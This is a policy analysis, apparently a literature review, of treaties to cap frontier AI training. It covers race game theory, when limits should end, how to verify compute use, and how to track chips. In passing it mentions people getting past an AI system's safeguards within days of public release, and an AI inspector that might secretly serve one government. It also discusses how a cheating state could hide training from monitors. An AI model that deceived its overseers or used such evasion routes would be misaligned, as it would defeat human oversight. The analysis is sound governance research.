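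The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. Openness about capabilities therefore usually makes a race safer than it would be if each country knew only its own capabilities, but it makes a very decisive race more dangerous. A race is safest when neither country knows even its own capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the United States thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Openness might have prevented that rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was behind in a close race and sped up its own satellite program.

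These results matter for the War on the Rocks proposal to declare large training runs without limiting them. Declarations would probably reduce the danger if a small lead is worth little, but could increase it if both governments think a small lead will be decisive. In a pause, inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting whether a country is complying but not how good its models are.

### Why more danger can weaken the agreement

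The risks in Gan's game are much lower than those in the scenario he uses to calculate catch-up times. When he puts the scenario's risks into the game, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the threat to restart is no longer believable. A country that restarts regains half of the control over AI, worth 2, but has only a 20% chance of surviving to benefit from it. The expected gain is therefore 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 that development costs, so a rational government would let its rival cheat.

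Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to race in response to cheating becomes believable. By month 10.4 the time available to respond is too short, so the agreement is self-enforcing for only about four months. Before month 6.1, the two countries would need another reason to comply.

A lower risk does not solve the problem either. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to race is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less. The countries would stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring cost half as much. Persuading governments that AI is dangerous makes them more willing to sign, but past a certain point it also makes them less willing to punish cheating by racing. They would then need a less dangerous penalty, such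 as cutting off the cheater's chips.

### A fixed term or conditions for ending the limits

Gan's calculations show how long a pause might hold, but the parties also have to decide when it should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares ways to make that decision for a cap on training compute that China and the NATO countries have signed. The parties could raise such a cap in stages rather than remove it all at once.

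Finke found no arms-control or environmental treaty with specific criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and should end. Most of those he studied only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

A fixed term is easy to check and has many precedents. The 1991 START treaty, for example, was to last 15 years, with the option of a five-year extension. But a treaty reaching its expiry date doesn't mean that AI has become safe. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of development, and anyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

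Conditions based on safety progress are closer to the agreement's purpose but harder to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system. Nobody got past its safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that took the first test as proof of safety would have relaxed a treaty's limits too early.

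Other conditions for lifting the limits have different weaknesses. If the parties waited for a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one deliberately. An expert council could judge the overall risk, but governments might not accept its judgment on something so important. They might also disagree about which risks count, since one might care most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI.

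Finke recommends a combination in which the limits would last for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. The ozone treaties followed the opposite order. Countries agreed in 1985 to study the problem and accepted binding limits two years later. Finke wants the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

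The most important difference between Finke's plan and MIRI's draft is what happens when the parties disagree. Finke's plan lets a country that wants to resume development reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, after which the limits expire. MIRI's draft keeps the limits in place until the United States and China both agree to relax them. Finke's terms are easier to accept for a government that doubts the danger, but MIRI's give more protection if the danger is real.

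Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. His concern is that an outside country could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, since the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months. He would omit the clause if no outsider could plausibly catch up.

Governments have interpreted such withdrawal clauses broadly. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used another to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not accept its withdrawal as valid. An open withdrawal at least gives the other side warning, unlike a secret breakout. But a country leaving under Finke's terms could keep all its chips, while MIRI's terms would require it to give them up first.

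At Gan's rate of one doubling every six months, a country would have about 1,000 times as much compute after five years. A forbidden training run that would have taken all its hardware a year at the start would then take about nine hours.

Shorter terms would reduce this danger. If less time remains in a pause than the follower needs to catch up, a secret advance can't put the follower ahead before the leader restarts. In Gan's main example, the first term could last almost 12 months, but a term that began one year into the pause would have to be shorter than 8.6 months, and one that began two years into it would have to be shorter than 5.7 months. Inspectors would have to check thoroughly for cheating before each renewal. Otherwise, the leader might agree to another term without knowing that the follower had already closed half the gap.

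## What inspectors could check, among members and outside them

Gan reduces monitoring to one number, the average rate at which inspectors would discover cheating. Whether real inspectors could reach that rate depends on how much a government lets them see and how much it can hide.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre did the work its owner declared, that this work followed the rules, that the data centre did nothing else, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so strengthening the other three would do little to stop it.

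### One declared data centre

Suppose a country has accepted a cap and declared a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The table lists ways to check it. The last column draws on Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and the Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

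| Check | What it can show | What it could reveal | Who has to agree | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare factory and sales records | How many chips the owner bought | Customers and purchases | Chipmakers, sellers and their governments | Ready for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Visit the site and install cameras | The declared chips are there and stay there | Size, layout and any secret users | Host government and owner | Ready |
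| Measure power or electric current | Whether the chips' activity fits the declaration | When and how hard the chips work | Host government and owner | Needs development |
| Record fingerprints of network traffic | Which data went in and out | Very little, if the device works | Both governments and the owner | Needs development |
| Use security features inside the chips | Which code and data the chips used | Models and data, if someone breaks the security | Chip designers and both governments | Basic features exist, trustworthy ones need years |
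| Re-run samples of the work elsewhere | Whether the declared work gives the declared results | Models, code and data, if the facility leaks | Both governments and the facility's host | Needs development |

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They would compare the number of chips in a data center with the number the factory shipped to the data center's owner, then leave cameras behind so that nobody could move the chips unnoticed. If both numbers are 10,000, the owner has probably not diverted chips to a secret site, though the count doesn't show what the chips are computing.

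A remote check could replace some of these visits. A chip would answer messages from trusted servers in known places, and the delay in its replies would show the farthest it could be from each server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies this method as new but not invasive. The method works only if the chip's owner cannot extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

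### Reading the chips' activity

Training tends to draw power in a different pattern from other computing. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but the operators of those data centres were not trying to hide anything.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the current drawn by a single chip can reveal training hidden among permitted work. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply, recorded the current during permitted work, and had software raise an alarm whenever the current later looked different. The software had no examples of training to learn from, yet it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds. The method depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work.

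There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings before investigating. Baker and colleagues estimate that tight margins of error could require a sensor for every data-centre chip, or millions worldwide. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

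The lower the cap, the more precise the sensors must be. Inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Running at half their capacity, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3×10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 99% of those operations, the missing 1% is equivalent to the work of 100 chips. Those chips would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in about eight months, so sensors with this precision could be useless for enforcing it. The same chips would need more than 600 years to reach a cap of 10^27, for which the same sensors could be quite adequate.

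Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips would perform about 8×10^24 operations in three months, eight times MIRI's cap. The methods could therefore work as intended and still miss a violation of MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the drafts.

### Checking work without reading it

Power readings cannot show which model an owner trained, or on what data. To find out, inspectors could repeat part of the training, but the owner would have to hand over its most valuable secrets. The main technical proposals try to avoid this with hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Nobody can work out a file from its hash, and changing the file changes the hash.

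*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would fingerprint everything that passed through and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the owner stored the original data. Inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a separate facility that both governments trusted. Computers there would repeat the work and report whether the results agreed with the declaration.

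Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false, k random challenges will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 challenges, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an owner that misreports 0.1% of its records. If the owner misreports 1%, 300 challenges give a 95% chance. The number of challenges needed does not grow with the size of the data centre, which makes sampling attractive for very large sites.

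The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not prevent the training itself. It works only if inspectors watch the building closely enough to know that it has no other cables or transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

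Nobody has yet built a shared facility of this kind for use under a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could supply and operate the computers while the inspected side controlled the room around them, searched people as they left and limited how much information came out. The two governments would still have to agree on a location. They would also have to decide how large a difference in results counts as suspicious, because repeating AI work does not always give exactly the same answer.

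### Chips that report on themselves

The most precise evidence would come from the AI chips. Many recent chips have features for "confidential computing", which let two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used these features to trial confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

A rival government would be a much tougher opponent than the participants in that trial. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that new features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips.

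Ansari thinks governments should ask for less than perfect security. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras that show whether someone has tampered with them, and AI inspectors could do the same. Detecting tampering would be enough if the other side could respond in time.

Scher and Thiergart also consider an AI inspector that both governments trust, which could examine everything and report only violations. This is the most speculative idea, because each government would have to be sure that the AI was not secretly working for the other.

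### How long the equipment would take

Estimates of the time needed vary with how much governments would build. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install external devices in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one device that attaches to existing chips. Harack and colleagues say governments could not yet verify a full agreement to regulate computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

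Small-scale trials of verification equipment have started. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo, describes building a trial system for repeating declared work, using one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. These projects should show which ideas survive an attack, but checking one rack is much easier than checking 10,000 chips controlled by an uncooperative state.

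A treaty would not have to wait for all of this. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can have chips switched off if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. Inspectors can easily check that a chip has no power, and doing so reveals no secrets. A government that wanted to start quickly could therefore accept either extensive inspection of its data centres or having many of their chips switched off.

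### Why proof can be dangerous to the country that gives it

Governments have often refused inspections even when they were not cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this as a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is keeping the agreement, but they may also reveal how to attack or outcompete that country.

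In their model, one country could secretly build a weapon while another watches. Each attempt costs the builder k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case the builder gains G. If the attempt fails, the watching country detects it with probability τ. Either success or detection ends the deal, and the builder loses its reward for complying, which can be at most S. Leaving out the small discount on later payoffs, the deal can deter cheating if

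[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

If λ is 10%, k is 1 and S is 20, inspections have to detect 17% of failed attempts when a successful weapon is worth 60, and 50% when it is worth 120.

Once inspections are thorough enough, the inspecting country learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep its promises. If that happens when inspections detect 30% of attempts, the two countries can agree on a detection rate between 17% and 30% when the weapon is worth 60, but no level of inspection satisfies both of them when it is worth 120.

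A stricter limit can move countries from the first situation to the second. Coe and Vaynman compare a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons with a limit of zero. A few secret weapons matter far more when nobody else has any than when everyone has a hundred. A secret training run of 10^27 operations would gain a country nothing under a cap of 10^27, but under a cap of 10^24 it would use a thousand times as much compute as anyone else could. The stricter treaty therefore needs better inspections, and a government that would have accepted milder ones may refuse to join. The stricter treaty may also be worth more to its members, which would raise S and partly offset these drawbacks.

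In Gan's model, cost limits how much monitoring countries will accept, but Coe and Vaynman think inspectors usually cost a trivial amount compared with an arms race. They find that if opening up to inspection did not endanger anyone, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

This conflict also arose in Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear them, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons,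 which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in the open. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so only inspectors could have checked them. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

The same data-centre chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and inspectors cannot tell which from outside. To limit what inspectors might see, Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep new AI facilities away from military and other sensitive sites. The trade-off between verification and secrecy should be worst for a country that keeps most things secret, because inspectors might learn about far more than AI. China therefore probably has more to fear from foreign inspectors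 than the United States does, though the United States has more valuable AI models for them to steal.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a more encouraging comparison. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty restricted inspectors' access to production sites. At one site, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

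Fingerprints and a shared facility are meant to do the same for AI. Inspectors would learn that a training run broke the rules, but not how the developer built its model. In the example above, this would raise the level of inspection the inspected country could safely accept. If that level rose from 30% to 60%, the stricter deal would become possible.

These methods would not hide everything. A government would still have to let foreigners examine its buildings, and it might not trust their equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest that countries could reduce the risk by delaying checks until the information is less sensitive, but this would also give a cheater more time. A year into Gan's pause, when the response window has shrunk to 8.6 months, a six-month delay would use up most of it.

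Switching the chips off would protect secrets better than any of these devices. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar solution for the 1920s and 1930s, when a ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but would also have deprived everyone of cars and lorries. A complete halt to computing in large data centres would likewise be easier to check than a partial one, but it would also stop useful work. Most proposals therefore let some work continue and need a way to inspect it.

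Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to ease if a neutral third party does the inspecting, countries can see more from outside, or their societies are more open. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to limit their weapons.

### Finding chips outside the agreement

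Even perfect checks on declared data centres would miss a large undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping members' declared chips under control, preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside that control, and detecting chips already outside it. For each task, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which a policy stops working.

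They think the necessary controls on declared and new chips could work even at low thresholds. As in MIRI's draft, inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and governments would halt production wherever tracking failed. A small theft would matter more under a low threshold, but tracking does not stop working at any particular size. A secret factory is not realistic today, and by the time one became possible, hidden data centres would probably be a bigger problem.

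Export controls give governments a reason to start tracking AI chips now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends developing export checks partly because a wider AI agreement could later use them.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, public information links 15.7 million to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5%, which would leave about 300,000. Either number is far more than a dangerous project would need, so the difference between them matters less than it may seem. A million chips as fast as H100s, all held by one owner, could perform 10^27 operations in 23 days.

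Knowing who bought a chip also does not show where it is. Researchers at Epoch AI have used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold about 15% of the world's chips, though they looked only for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually see. A site with 1,000 uses the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 looks like many ordinary commercial buildings.

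Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center becomes detectable at roughly 10,000 H100s. If the owner is actively hiding it, they cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s going undetected. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A threshold in chips can be converted into a threshold for training. In one year, 10,000 H100s running at half capacity perform about 1.6×10^26 operations. A country would need around 63,000 to reach a cap of 10^27 in that time, so satellites would have a good chance of finding the site unless the country went to great lengths to hide it. It would need only about 630 to reach a cap of 10^25 and 63 to reach MIRI's cap, so satellites would be little use in enforcing either. A violator might also spread training over many sites to evade detection, so Harack and colleagues assume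 that inspectors would have to cover small data centres.

Countries outside the agreement are the hardest to watch. Members can observe them by satellite without permission, but need access to their airspace to fly aircraft over them and the cooperation of their power companies to get electricity records. Without that help, members would have to depend on satellites, sales records and people who know about a project there.

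People who work on AI projects might be the best source of information about secret training. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now because they need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a large project can have many potential whistleblowers. But a secret project could use a smaller group of carefully chosen people, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report it. Evaluators inside companies would face the same problem, and they would see only the companies that let them in.

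### Why better algorithms bring in more countries

As algorithms improve, a cap on training compute must be lowered to keep preventing dangerous models, and smaller and poorer groups become able to break it. The table shows how many H100s running at half capacity could train a dangerous model within a year, and their cost at $30,000 each, if training takes 10^27 operations today and that requirement falls by two-thirds each year.

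| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 63,000 | $1.9 billion |
| 2 | 1.1×10^26 | 7,000 | $210 million |
| 4 | 1.2×10^25 | 780 | $23 million |
| 6 | 1.4×10^24 | 87 | $2.6 million |

At first, only governments and very large companies could afford the chips, but after four years many universities and medium-sized companies could too. Better and cheaper chips would make this happen sooner.

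The site also becomes harder to find. After about 20 months, training the model takes fewer than 10,000 chips, and satellites can no longer reliably find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is about the size of the facility in the last row. Millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity to a facility of that size.

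An agreement could therefore start with enough members and later have too few, even if nobody left. At first, the United States and China together might control the largest projects. Four years later, they would need help from almost every country that had bought a few hundred advanced chips, including countries that had no part in writing the rules. They could reduce this problem by tracking new chips from the beginning. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to search for chips sold earlier, which gradually wear out.

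Waiting leaves inspectors with more chips to find. If the world's stock grows to 200 million chips by the end of 2028 and inspectors fail to trace 1.5% of them, 3 million will be untraced. Ansari adds that once the best monitoring technology has been developed, chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer.

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably cannot prevent a given capability forever by controlling compute. They propose using verification to understand the most advanced systems and prepare defences before others can build those systems. This approach suits a temporary agreement much better than it suits MIRI's halt, which might last for decades.

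MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, the facility in the example would stay above 10,000 chips for about four and a half years instead of 20 months, and would take about 16 years instead of six to fall below 100. But inspectors would then have to find out what researchers were working on, and counting chips or measuring their power would help very little with that.
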